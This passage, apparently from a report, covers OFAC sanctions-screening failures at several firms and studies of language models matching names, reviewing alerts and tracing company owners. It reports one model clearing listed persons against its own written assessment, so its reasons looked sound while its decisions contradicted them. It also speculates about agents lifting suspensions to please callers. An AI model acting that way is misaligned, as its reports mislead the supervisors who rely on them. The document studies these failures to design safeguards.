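The online broker TradeStation had a similar problem with its location controls. OFAC (2026) found that for nearly a year from June 2021, TradeStation let customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea trade on its platform. According to Mondaq's *OFAC Settles Violations of Sanctions Involving Prohibited Securities Trading*, to install an update, an employee switched off the software that blocked users by location and did not switch it back on. New software had accidentally disabled a second layer of protection, and the automated tool for testing the controls had also failed.

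An agent that gets no warning from such a tool cannot tell whether the customer is in a permitted country or the tool is off. An agent could therefore do worse than a human who notices that the warnings have stopped. The firm can reduce this risk by regularly sending the tool a test case that should trigger a warning.

### Owners missing from the data

Almaz Antey Telecommunications was not on the SDN List when Cobham's subsidiary supplied it, but it was blocked because its listed parent owned 51 percent of it. A name search could have found the connection only because the two companies had similar names. Cobham later bought a tool that flags companies known to belong to listed parties.

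OFAC seldom publicly penalises American companies for failing to identify entities majority-owned by sanctioned parties. Morrison Foerster describes the action against the manufacturer Haas Automation, which paid OFAC about $1 million in January 2025, as one of the few such cases.

Sometimes the firm already holds the ownership information. In May 2023, an analyst at Bank of America mistakenly dismissed an alert about a newly listed individual. The alert showed that this person owned a business, which was therefore blocked as well, but the business's account stayed open. The bank recognised the problem 14 months after the listing, and by then it had processed six transactions totalling $340 for the business. An agent that read the whole alert could have recognised that the business was blocked, but in the Cobham case it would have needed a source of ownership data.

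### Alerts closed by mistake

In May 2018, OFAC listed Walter Alexander Del Nogal Marquez, who had a supplementary card on another person's American Express account. A few days later, the company's software raised a "high confidence" alert because his name, date of birth and Venezuelan identity number matched the list entry. OFAC (2022) found that the first analyst closed the alert, although company procedure required a second review. American Express processed 214 transactions on the account, worth $155,189, before the account closed in July.

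A language model would probably catch three matching identifiers, but so would a simple rule. American Express responded by automating enforcement of its procedure, and its software now notifies compliance leaders if someone closes a high-confidence alert without a second review. A firm using an AI agent can go further by denying it permission to close such alerts, which is safer than relying on a written instruction.

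Most of Bank of America's violations began with software that selected intermediary banks for cross-border payments. The bank automated this selection in 2021, using a directory from an outside vendor. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the directory still contained banks that OFAC had blocked. The bank screened each payment after the software had selected the intermediaries, but 403 payments worth $14.3 million went to or through 35 blocked banks. Some left before the bank had updated its filter. Analysts approved others after mistaking the alerts for false positives. A "suppression rule" automatically released the rest, because their alerts had exactly the same details as one that an analyst had already cleared.

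An AI agent could make this danger of a false hit list worse by treating its own earlier decisions as precedents. A firm can limit the damage by making old clearances expire whenever OFAC changes its lists and having people recheck a sample of those clearances.

In January 2023, the bank introduced an automated process that removed blocked banks from the directory, so the payment software could no longer choose them. A firm could similarly restrict a purchasing agent to suppliers that have already passed screening. This restriction depends on the quality of the list, and the bank's violations through blocked banks continued until March 2025.

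### Alerts that nobody acted on

Bank of America's customer screening system ranked some alerts as low or medium priority even when the name and date of birth exactly matched those of a blocked person. While those alerts were pending, three blocked people made 31 transactions worth $56,258. The bank corrected the ranking in February 2024, six months after first identifying the flaw. It also rescreened all its customers in 2023 while changing platforms, which produced more alerts than the bank was prepared to handle.

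AI agents could plausibly help most with backlogs like this, because software can read thousands of waiting alerts in a day and move the exact matches to the top. The agent would still have to pass those cases to investigators, so if a bank bought the agent and cut investigators, the backlog might only shift from reading alerts to investigating them.

An agent could also find earlier decisions that staff had forgotten. American Life Insurance Company paid OFAC $178,421 after insuring schools and other entities in the United Arab Emirates that Iran's government owned or controlled. Morrison Foerster reports that at least one of these entities had previously applied and been turned down because of sanctions concerns.

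A correct decision can still fail when other employees carry it out. At American Express, a money-laundering analyst spotted Marquez in June 2018, and the company suspended the account the next day. The employee who entered the suspension did not record that it was for sanctions, so when the account holder phoned to ask about it, a customer service worker lifted the suspension. Staff then tried to suspend the account again but used the wrong code, and seven more transactions went through. The company has since created a suspension code that nobody can remove without the sanctions team's approval.

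Bank of America made a similar mistake in April 2025. It had restricted two business accounts because OFAC had listed someone authorised to sign for them. About a week later, the business's owner, the listed person's adult child, asked to move the money to an unrestricted account. Staff who misunderstood the rules approved the request and transferred $189,869. Sanctions staff caught the error before the owner could use the money.

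A firm that replaces these workers with several AI agents keeps this weakness. A customer service agent built to solve the caller's problem could lift a suspension just as the American Express employee did, and might do so more often if callers learn what to ask. A restriction that the agent has no power to remove prevents this.

When Apple identified SIS in 2017, it stopped payments on the SIS account at once. But SIS had transferred some of its apps to another company in 2015, and Apple kept paying that company for months. An agent that blocks a customer must also trace any property the customer has transferred since it was listed.

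### What the errors cost

OFAC classed all six cases in the table as non-egregious.

| Case | Value of dealings | Self-disclosed | Base penalty | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobham (2018) | $745,342 | Yes | $125,010 | $87,507 |
| Apple (2019) | $1,152,868 | Yes | $576,434 | $466,912 |
| Amazon (2020) | About $269,000 | Yes | $134,523 | $134,523 |
| American Express (2022) | $155,189 | No | $574,000 | $430,500 |
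| TradeStation (2026) | $4,442,645 | Yes | $2,221,322 | $1,110,661 |
| Bank of America (2026) | $14,834,082 | Mostly not | $11,662,930 | $11,662,930 |

American Express is the only firm that paid more than the value of its dealings, because the penalty schedule rounds up the value of each transaction and the company had 214 small ones. If the company had disclosed them voluntarily, the base penalty would have been half their value, or about $77,600. A firm whose agent makes many small payments runs the same risk of a penalty larger than the payments themselves.

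Slow correction also counted against Bank of America. The bank learned in March 2022 that its directory contained blocked banks, but it ran only one narrow review of past payments. It did not find the full extent of the problem until OFAC demanded information in January 2025. Mr. Sanctions reports that the bank's disclosures were piecemeal and that it received no credit for cooperation or improvements. In a 2014 settlement for $16,562,700, OFAC had already criticised the bank for taking more than two years to fix a flaw it had found in a screening tool.

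OFAC does not always fine a firm for an error, but it may take the error into account in a later case. In 2015, American Express issued a prepaid card to a listed man and processed 41 transactions for him because of human error and defects in its screening system. OFAC (2020) issued a formal finding of violation but no fine. TradeStation received a cautionary letter in 2021 about other problems with its location controls, and Paul Hastings' *OFAC Settlement Highlights Importance of Testing and Auditing Sanctions Compliance Controls* notes that OFAC counted the letter against the firm in 2026.

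These cases also affect what value to use for L, the loss from a miss, in the cost rule for alerts. American Express paid $430,500 for 214 violations that all followed from one wrongly closed alert, so the loss from that miss was the full $430,500. With that value for L, a $30 review and a reviewer who misses one blocked person in ten, a bank should escalate any alert with more than about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being a true match. If it instead used the roughly $2,000 paid per violation, it would clear every alert with less than about a 1.7 percent chance. Both results assume that OFAC finds and penalises every miss. When an agent screens customers, L has to include the losses from everything a missed customer does until someone notices.

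### Blaming the tool

OFAC's *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments*, published in May 2019, names five essential parts of a compliance programme: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. An appendix lists common root causes of violations, including faults in screening software. In its examples, firms did not update their software when the lists changed, left out identifiers such as bank codes, or ignored alternative spellings such as "Kuba" for Cuba. Missing the spelling "Krimea" is the same type of error, and OFAC had described the problem of outdated files years before the Bank of America case.

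OFAC gave firms no reduction in penalty for having relied on a tool. Cobham's compliance director relied on the software when approving the July 2014 shipment, and OFAC treated that approval as an aggravating factor. OFAC also thought the subsidiary should have noticed that its customer had nearly the same name as a blocked company. Apple attributed its error to its screening tool, but OFAC found that the number and duration of the failures showed "reckless disregard" for sanctions. Bank of America received no reduction even though some of its violations began with a vendor's mistake.

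OFAC counted it in favour of Cobham, Amazon and American Express that they replaced or repaired their software afterwards. It also told firms that use screening software to make sure it is robust and that staff understand how it works. Cobham's staff evidently did not know what "fuzzy" meant in their screening software. Few firms could describe precisely how a language model behaves, so testing it on known cases matters more than reading the vendor's description.

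### Machine errors and knowing violations

Penalties are far higher for knowing violations. OFAC (2024) settled with Aiotec, a German company, for $14,550,000 over one apparent violation, a conspiracy to cause an American company to sell a plastics plant indirectly to Iran. Bank of America paid less for 475 apparent violations. SCG Plastics, a Thai company that concealed the Iranian origin of the resin it sold, paid $20 million. GVA Capital received the statutory maximum penalty for its four dealings, while American Express paid about 0.13 percent of its maximum and Amazon about 0.013 percent.

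Strict liability thus makes a firm liable for an unintentional machine error, but what people knew still greatly affects the penalty. According to National Law Review, OFAC classed IMG Academy's case as non-egregious although the school had not done basic screening and the names involved exactly matched entries on the sanctions list. The base penalty was $1.72 million.

Bank of America's other penalties from the same day are a less reliable comparison, because the agencies were punishing different conduct under different laws. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that handles anti-money-laundering rules, imposed $1.2 billion. TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities* explains that this sum credits $750 million from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national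 banks. *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026) reports that the bank admitted wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. OFAC's share was about 1 percent of the total.

Going by the descriptions from OFAC and the law firms, none of these cases involved an AI agent. The closest parallel concerns money laundering. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes an OCC order against a bank whose automated system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some it should have escalated. A high closure rate can be right, since even a perfect reviewer would close 99 percent of the alerts in the invented bank. To find out whether a system closes the right ones, a bank has to reopen and investigate some of the closed alerts.

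## Experiments with language models on names and alerts

A bank that reopens closed alerts still has to find out which customers are really on a sanctions list. Researchers can avoid this problem by building test cases with known answers, as three recent studies of language models do. In the simplest, the model decides whether two names match, and in the most realistic, it decides whether to clear or escalate alerts under a written policy.

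### Comparing two names

Fuzzy matching ignores what the words in a name mean. "NPC International" is one edit away from "NVC International", a different company, but 12 edits away from "N.P.C. Int'l", which is the same company. Both pairs come from Allen and Hatfield's test data.

Other fuzzy methods avoid some of these errors. Jaro-Winkler gives extra weight to letters at the start of a name. Token methods split names into words and sort them, so word order does not matter. A "weighted ratio" runs several methods, adjusts their scores and keeps the highest. Software can also normalise the text first, for example by deleting full stops and turning "intl" into "international". This fixes the NPC example, but a rule that turns "St." into "Street" would change "St. Mary's Lane" to "Street Mary's Lane".

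To test whether language models do better, Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each one with an identical copy, a random string, a harmless variation, and a string that looked close but meant something else. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to generate the close strings, which they reviewed in small batches. Eight other models then rated all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a certain match.

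On average, the four larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11 percent more of the true matches. Four smaller models from the same developers cut false positives by 80 percent and found as many extra matches as the larger ones. The detection gain was larger over the average fuzzy method, at 40 percent on raw text and about 17 percent when the text was normalised first. A bank with a crude search therefore has more to gain from a model than one with well-maintained software.

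The models' advantage in rejecting near misses was larger for addresses than for names. OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) explains that the agency's tool applies fuzzy logic only to names, so a model could clearly help with addresses.

The models' scores bunched near 0 and 100, and raising the threshold from 80 to 95 barely changed the results. This makes it easier to choose a threshold, which helps because OFAC declines to recommend one. But the scores are a poor substitute for the probabilities the cost rule requires. In the earlier example, a firm should escalate any alert with more than a 1 in 6,000 chance of being genuine, and a whole number out of 100 cannot express a chance that small.

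Speed is the main obstacle. The larger models took about three minutes over 400 comparisons, and the fuzzy methods took seven milliseconds. At those rates, comparing each of the invented bank's 100,000 customers with 17,000 listed names would take the fuzzy methods about eight hours. A model working through the pairs one at a time would need 24 years. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, which uses the model only for uncertain pairs:

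1. If the two strings are identical, score them 100.
2. Otherwise, compute the weighted ratio. Score the pair 0 if the ratio is below 45 and 100 if it is above 98.
3. Send every remaining pair to a language model.

The cascade cut the running time by 45 percent with almost no change in accuracy. Using only the fastest model halved the running time again. However, the researchers chose the bounds of 45 and 98 using results from the same test data, so another set of names might need different bounds. A listed name written in an unfamiliar way can also score below 45, and the cascade then never passes it to the model.

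This is less likely in the test data than it would be in a bank. The data contain no personal names and cover ten countries whose main languages use the Roman alphabet, whereas the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The 92 percent also applies to a sample in which half the pairs match and a quarter are deliberate near misses, so a bank cannot use that figure to estimate how many alerts it would save.

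### Comparing two records

Real alerts usually contain more than a name. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists and other public records from 45 jurisdictions. One pair describes two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different identity numbers and fathers, but OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher scored the pair 0.98 out of 1 as a match.

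Smith and colleagues report a score of 91.3 percent for that matcher and 98 to 99 percent for the best language models. These figures are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of claimed matches that are real, and recall is the share of real matches that the method finds. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

When most pairs match, even a useless method can have a high F1. In this dataset 77 percent of pairs match, so a program that always answered "same" would have an F1 of 87 percent. The error rates below, calculated from the published results, are more informative.

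| Method | F1 | Real matches missed | Different pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rule | 91.3% | 0.6% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 1.3% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 14B (open model) | 97.8% | 0.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 8.0% | 3% |

The rule almost never misses a match, but it also wrongly matches most of the non-matching pairs. OpenSanctions accepts this because its analysts check the results. GPT-4o avoids nearly all of those errors but misses slightly more real matches. If it had the same error rates on the invented bank's 2,019 alerts, it would wrongly match about 78 of the 2,000 innocent customers and find nearly all of the 19 blocked ones. Only about a fifth of the matches it reported would be real, compared with 99 percent in the dataset.

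The miss rates may also be misleadingly low. A third of the pairs are links that OpenSanctions' system created automatically once analysts had merged two people or organisations, and all of these count as matches. If GPT-4o got all of them right, it missed about 1.6 percent of the matches that analysts had judged themselves.

Claude Opus 4.5 missed far more matches than the older GPT-4o, so a bank cannot assume that a newer model will be safer. The language models erred mostly on names written in different scripts and on small discrepancies, such as dates one day apart, which they treated as proof of a different person.

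OpenSanctions now uses language models in its own work. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* describes a system in which one model acts as an analyst and a second looks for reasons the first might be wrong. Any disagreement goes to a human. In one case, the first model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician whose name, birth month and ethnicity matched. The second flagged that one record placed him in the Ningxia delegation to the National People's Congress and the other in Gansu's. But the models have had trouble recognising that a defence minister could later become prime minister.

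Matching a bank's customer to a list can be much harder than matching one public record to another. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 11,846 real cases in which a watchlist search had flagged a TikTok Pay user. Only 156 of them, or 1.3 percent, were true matches, which is close to the rate in the invented bank. GPT-4o on its own missed 46 of the 156 and wrongly matched about 4,000 other users.

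The same model scored 99 percent on OpenSanctions' data. Its training data may have included some of those public records, and it had no access to the rules that TikTok's compliance staff apply. Help from those staff improved the results considerably. He and colleagues built an agent that checks its own reasoning, asks an expert when its confidence is moderate or low, and stores the answer for later cases. After 3,121 questions, about one for every four cases, it missed only nine true matches but still wrongly matched about 1,400 users. In a test with 100 questions, the agent found more true matches when experts could explain their decisions than when they gave only the correct answer.

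### Deciding alerts under a written policy

Unlike a matching program, a level-1 reviewer must escalate when the evidence is inconclusive, even if the customer is probably someone else. Huyut tested this decision in November 2026, using a 291-word bank policy and 12,200 synthetic customers.

The customers included 1,200 listed persons. Some appeared under their exact name or a known alias, and others under a Turkish spelling, with a typing error or with the words in a different order. Half of the 1,200 had the date of birth on the list, and the rest had a minor discrepancy that the policy required reviewers to tolerate, such as a swapped day and month. The 11,000 innocent customers included namesakes born at least five years before or after the listed person, and "near-name" customers, who had a listed person's date of birth and a similar-looking family name. The other innocent customers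 represented the general population.

A fuzzy search raised the alerts. For each alert, three open models, which a bank can run on its own machines, had to assess the name and the date of birth, choose whether to clear or escalate, and give a reason. Huyut compared the models with three simple rules. One escalated every alert, and another escalated only exact matches on the date of birth. The third applied the policy's date test, clearing customers whose dates conflicted and escalating everyone else.

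| Method | Listed persons missed | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0% | 135.5 |
| Exact date rule | 49.1% | 24.4 |
| Policy date rule | 1.8% | 24.4 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| gemma-4-31b | 1.5% | 0.6 |

The miss rates cover only listed persons for whom the search had raised an alert. The exact date rule missed about half of them because half had a small discrepancy in their dates.

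All three models escalated fewer innocent customers than the policy date rule. The rule could not clear near-name customers, because their dates matched and their names had already scored high enough to raise an alert. A model could detect that the family name was different. Of the 1,653 innocent customers with alerts, Gemma escalated 7 and the rule escalated 298.

### The error that reversed the safety result

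Huyut registered a safety test before running any model on the study data. A model would pass if the data showed that its miss rate was less than two percentage points above the policy date rule's. All three models passed.

But the rule's 1.8 percent miss rate was suspicious, because the listed customers were supposed to have only dates that the policy tolerated. A rule that applied the policy exactly should have escalated them all. Huyut traced the misses to the program that generated the customers. When changing one digit of a birth day produced an impossible day or one after the 28th, the program used the 18th instead. A person born on 31 March could therefore become a customer born on 18 March, which counts as a conflict under the policy, not a minor discrepancy.

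This affected 21 listed customers, and the search raised alerts on 20 of them. The rule correctly cleared all 20, but the analysis counted each as a miss. The models wrongly escalated nearly all of them, and the analysis counted those escalations as correct. Without the faulty cases, the rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6 to 2.2 percent. The upper ends of the confidence intervals were 2.5 to 3.2 points above the rule's miss rate, so none of the models passed.

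Huyut published both results. The corrected one is the better guide to how well the models follow the policy, but it favours the date rule, because without the faulty cases no listed person in the test has a conflicting birth date, so the rule cannot miss anyone. Real lists contain wrong birth dates, and listed people may use false ones. A bank's date rule would miss some of these people, and a model that also weighed the name might catch a few. The synthetic data cannot show how often this would happen.

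### How each model missed listed people

The models missed similar numbers of listed persons for quite different reasons. The table leaves out the faulty cases.

| Model | Missed, out of 1,097 | Called the date a conflict | Called the name different | Cleared against its own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| gemma-4-31b | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

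Deepseek was too strict about dates. All but one of its misses involved a minor date discrepancy, although the policy told it not to treat these as conflicts. In the full set, deepseek missed about 1 in 28 of the listed persons with a slightly wrong date, but only 1 of the 558 whose dates agreed with the list. Smith and colleagues found the same weakness in other models.

Gemma's misses came mostly from misjudging names. It treated some names with reordered words or typing errors as different names, although the policy also prohibited this. This tendency may partly explain why it cleared so many customers with near-matching names.

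Qwen's failure is the most troubling for a bank that relies on written reasons. In 17 of its 24 misses, its assessment of the evidence required escalation, but it cleared the customer. A supervisor who read only the written reason would find a sound analysis and might approve the file without noticing that the decision contradicted it.

This failure is also the easiest to catch, because the models gave their assessments in separate fields. A short program could compare those assessments with the decision and escalate any alert where the two did not match. That would have reduced qwen's misses from 24 to seven, though it might also have escalated some innocent customers whom qwen had cleared despite its own assessments. The check would not have helped with deepseek or gemma, whose wrong decisions followed from wrong assessments.

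### When 98 percent is too low

The models described the date of birth correctly in 98.3 to 98.5 percent of alerts. That is good for a language model reading a written policy, but a few lines of ordinary code can compare two dates without errors. A bank that gave this step to a model would be accepting avoidable mistakes.

A miss rate of around 2 percent can also be expensive for a bank. Suppose the invented bank's 2,019 alerts resembled Huyut's, a review costs $30, a miss costs $200,000, and human reviewers overlook one blocked person in ten. The table compares each method with sending every alert to a human, using the results that exclude the faulty cases.

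| Method | Saved on reviews | Expected cost of extra misses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy date rule | $49,000 | $0 | +$49,000 |
| gemma-4-31b | $59,500 | $53,000 | +$6,500 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | $52,500 | $65,500 | −$13,000 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | $57,000 | $75,000 | −$18,000 |

The models save more reviews than the date rule, but the few blocked persons they miss cost the bank most or all of the saving. These amounts are illustrative, and the models would compare better if each miss cost less or if the bank had fewer blocked persons among its alerts. The comparison also assumes that the date rule misses nobody, which is true of the synthetic customers but unlikely in practice.

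Huyut proposes dividing the decision instead. Ordinary code would compare the dates, and the model would judge only the name. It could clear a customer on the name alone only if it was confident and the name was not a near-transliteration of a listed one. Huyut did not test this arrangement, but the recorded misses give a rough idea of what it might achieve. If code had overruled every mistaken date conflict and nothing else had changed, deepseek's misses would have fallen from 21 to three and gemma's from 17 to 11. Qwen's would have fallen from 24 to 18, or to one with the consistency check as well. A model asked only about names might answer differently, so the arrangement would still need to be tested.

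Gemma's remaining misses would all be names that it wrongly called different, so a bank using it would need people to recheck a sample of the names it cleared. Huyut recommends that people review samples of cleared alerts in general, since they will look at the escalated ones anyway. Huyut also notes that EU rules will soon require meaningful human intervention in some automated decisions.

### Names the first search does not find

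Most of the listed persons missed in Huyut's experiment never reached a model, because the fuzzy search did not find them. The search found every exact name and alias, but only 69 percent of the Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". It found 90.5 percent of the Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names. In total, the search missed 83 of the 1,200 listed persons, and a bank using it would still miss them if it replaced its reviewers with a perfect model. The models missed between 17 and 25 of the rest.

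Huyut also tried adding embeddings, which turn each name into a list of numbers so that software can look for names with similar numbers. This raised the share of Arabic-origin names found from 69 to 74 percent, and of Cyrillic names from 90.5 to 96 percent, but it also produced 1,560 more alerts. Research on related languages suggests why the gain was modest. *TajPersLexon* (2026) took Tajik words, written in the Cyrillic alphabet, and tested whether search methods could find each word's Persian form, written in the Arabic alphabet, among 1,000 wrong candidates. Four general-purpose embedding models picked the right word at most 0.3 percent of the time, while a conventional text search, BM25, succeeded about 98 percent of the time. The test used ordinary words rather than personal names, but it suggests that embeddings designed to capture the meaning of whole sentences may be poorly suited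 to comparing spellings.

Language models can have trouble with unfamiliar scripts even when they see both names. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, asked models whether two names belonged to the same person, using 601 people with a known alias, birth name, nickname or pseudonym. They changed only the script of the names. When the question was in Marathi, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 percent of the matching pairs in the Latin alphabet and 8.5 percent in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. In both scripts, it correctly rejected more than 98 percent of the pairs that named different people.

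The task is harder than matching two spellings, because a person's pseudonym may look nothing like their birth name. That partly explains why the model did poorly even in Latin letters. But Gopal and colleagues found that its internal scores for "yes" and "no" contained more information than its answers. Matching pairs usually scored higher than different ones, but the threshold for answering "yes" was too high. In a test on 120 people, adding a constant to the score for Marathi questions raised the share of matches the model recognised from about 6 to 81 percent, and the share of different people it wrongly matched from about 1 to 5 percent.

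A bank that runs an open model can read these scores and make a similar correction, but it has to measure the correction for each model and script. Another small model, Gemma-2-2b, had the opposite bias and wrongly accepted three-quarters of the non-matching pairs in Devanagari. Qwen did much better with the established Latin spellings of names, but automatic conversion to Latin letters did not reliably help because it seldom produced those spellings. A screening agent should therefore use the aliases and original-script names in a list entry before generating its own spellings. Models can also be trained on the structure of names. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, first trained a model to identify the parts of Indian names and then to match names for customer identity checks.

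### Newer models and the option to abstain

Huyut used moderately sized models with reasoning switched off and notes that larger or reasoning models may do better. A test on historical records gives some idea of how newer models behave. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked models whether pairs of names from the Mongol world, written in various languages and scripts, referred to the same person. The models could answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous".

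Given only the names, four commercial models (Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6) abstained on 64 to 96 percent of 316 pairs. When they decided, they were right at least 96.5 percent of the time. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, never abstained and was right on only 67 percent. For 108 of the pairs, the models then received a short sourced description of each person. With these descriptions, the commercial models got 99 to 100 percent right, and Qwen3-8B got 88 percent.

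Five of the pairs were different people with identical names. Given only the names, none of the five models got any of these pairs right, counting abstentions as incorrect. With the descriptions, they got 24 of the 25 answers right and abstained on the other. When Qwen3-8B saw only descriptions, it correctly told ten pairs of people apart, but it wrongly judged each pair to be the same person when it also saw their names.

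The commercial models' caution is encouraging for sanctions screening. An agent that behaved this way would escalate or ask for more information when an alert contained only a name, and could settle many cases once it had a date of birth or a career history. But Chen and Zhang chose pairs with good evidence on both sides. A bank's customer file may contain very little, and a sanctioned customer may have supplied false details. The experiment also did not penalize the models for abstaining, whereas an agent that escalated 96 percent of a bank's alerts would save the bank's reviewers almost no work.

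In all these experiments, the model compares two names or two records. In the Cypriot case, such a comparison helps only after someone has found the holding company and its shareholder. None of the experiments tests whether a model can find the owners or add up their shares under the 50 Percent Rule. Good results at matching records do not show that a model can do either, because a company and its parent are different entities and often have different names.

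## Studies of tracing owners through company records

The records an agent could use to find a company's owners are incomplete, and some are closed to it.

### What the records contain

A company register may name a company's directors and shareholders, while a beneficial-ownership register is meant to name the people who ultimately own or control it. The United Kingdom publishes a beneficial-ownership register, and companies there must report anyone who holds more than 25 percent of the shares or votes or can replace most of the board. They must confirm their entries at least once a year.

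*α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy, 2021) compared an August 2021 copy of this register with lists of subsidiaries that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The filings contained 1,362 links between a parent and a British subsidiary, and the researchers could not trace 355 of them, or 26 percent, through the register. They matched companies by name, so some of these failures probably reflect different spellings rather than missing owners. In 39 percent of the links they could trace, the parent owned the subsidiary directly. About a fifth had at least three companies between the parent and the subsidiary, and one had eleven.

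The register gives stakes only in bands of 25 to 50, 50 to 75 and 75 to 100 percent. It can also miss owners whose stakes OFAC would add together. If three blocked persons each hold 20 percent of a company, the company is blocked, but their shares alone don't require any of them to appear in the register. *Distance from the Truth* (2026) warns of the same problem in American customer checks, which generally look for owners of 25 percent or more. Some entries in the register are also wrong. With each band counted at its midpoint, the stakes in a correct entry could total at most 150 percent, but Polovnikov and colleagues found 25,160 companies with higher totals.

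Other registers have defects too. *Open Data Quality Evaluation* (2020) found problems in 15 of 55 data fields in the British company register, 8 of 42 in Norway's, 7 of 14 in Estonia's and 11 of 22 in Latvia's. The study counted affected fields, so its figures do not show how many companies have wrong entries.

The SEC lists, known as Exhibit 21, give subsidiaries' names and places of incorporation. Companies may leave out subsidiaries that are not significant, so *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) treats the exhibit as a minimum list. Commercial databases cover more of the world. *Uncovering Offshore Financial Centers* (2017) took 71 million ownership links from one of them, Orbis, but warned that data was more likely to be missing for offshore centres.

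Leaked documents fill a few of these gaps. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists has merged five leaks, including the Panama Papers, into a database of about 814,000 offshore entities. *Complex Systems of Secrecy* (2023) used fuzzy name matching to find 26 of 41 sanctioned Russian oligarchs in leaked records. But the newest of the five leaks dates from 2021, so the database cannot show what the owners have done since.

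### Who may look

The United States has stopped collecting ownership information from its own companies. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, millions of them were due to report their owners to FinCEN. The Treasury suspended enforcement against domestic companies on 2 March 2025, and an interim rule exempted them on 26 March. About 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*). FinCEN will also delete the information it holds about Americans (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026)).

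Foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must still report their foreign owners. But domestic companies are exempt, so a Delaware company owned by a blocked foreigner does not have to report that owner to FinCEN. FinCEN's database was never public, so most payment agents could not have searched it even before the exemption. The Corporate Transparency Act remains law, and Butler Snow's *FinCEN finalizes changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* describes the exemption as "not necessarily" the end of domestic reporting.

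The European Union still collects the information but restricts who can see it. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to the registers, and people outside government must now show a legitimate interest to see them, as the industry federation FEBIS explains. In May 2026, the court confirmed that access on this condition is compatible with fundamental rights (PwC Deutschland's *ECJ* (2026)).

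In practice, access has varied widely. A year after the 2022 ruling, a successful request in Germany took between 24 hours and several weeks, according to Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers*. Ireland refused access when the organisation tested registers in 14 EU countries in 2025 (Transparency International Ireland's *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (2025)). According to the data vendor Kyckr, people with a legitimate interest could lawfully get access in 23 of 27 member states, but only 44.4 percent of the registers were open in practice to journalists, researchers and regulated firms from outside the EU.

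Since 10 November 2026, EU law has required registers to answer such requests within 12 working days, according to Kyckr. An American payment company that asks about the Cypriot holding company could therefore wait more than two weeks, even if Cyprus meets the deadline. Member states have until July 2027 to adopt the rest of the directive (eucrim's *New Anti-Money Laundering Directive (AMLD 6)*). Baker McKenzie's *European Union new UBO rules come into force* (2026) describes a separate EU regulation that will link the national registers and set a common ownership threshold of 25 percent, so the registers may still omit smaller stakes that OFAC adds together.

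### Finding a company's family

Even when the records are open, an agent has to find the right one among millions. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, Gupta (2026) measured how hard this is, using 6.6 million US government contract records in which suppliers name their ultimate parent. He sorted 13,716 genuine pairs of subsidiary and parent by how similar their names were. The names were identical in 55 percent of pairs and shared a distinctive word in 21.5 percent. The other 23.5 percent shared no distinctive word, as with Blue Aerospace LLC and its parent, HEICO Corp.

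Comparing all 114,230 entities would take 6.5 billion comparisons, so matching systems first pick a smaller set of candidate pairs. Computer scientists call this step "blocking", which is unrelated to blocking property under sanctions law. Gupta tried seven ways of picking candidates. Two looked for shared words, so they could not find pairs that had none. The others used short runs of letters, alphabetical order, sound, addresses or embeddings, and each found less than 3 percent of the pairs without a shared word. All seven together found 6.8 percent, so the person or model meant to judge the candidates would never have seen the other 93.2 percent.

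Gupta also gave pairs directly to five matching methods. The methods matched nearly all the pairs with identical names and up to 64 percent of those that shared a word, but at most 4.7 percent of those with no shared word. The two Almaz-Antey companies in the Cobham case shared a distinctive name, so they belong to the easier group. Addresses helped little because 94 percent of the parents had none in the data. Holding companies often do no business of their own, and these parents had never received a contract themselves.

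None of the five methods was a large language model, which might have learned from its training data that HEICO owns Blue Aerospace. Such knowledge would help with well-known groups but not with a shell company founded last month. Gupta concludes that systems should find candidates by consulting ownership filings, because the names alone do not show who owns whom.

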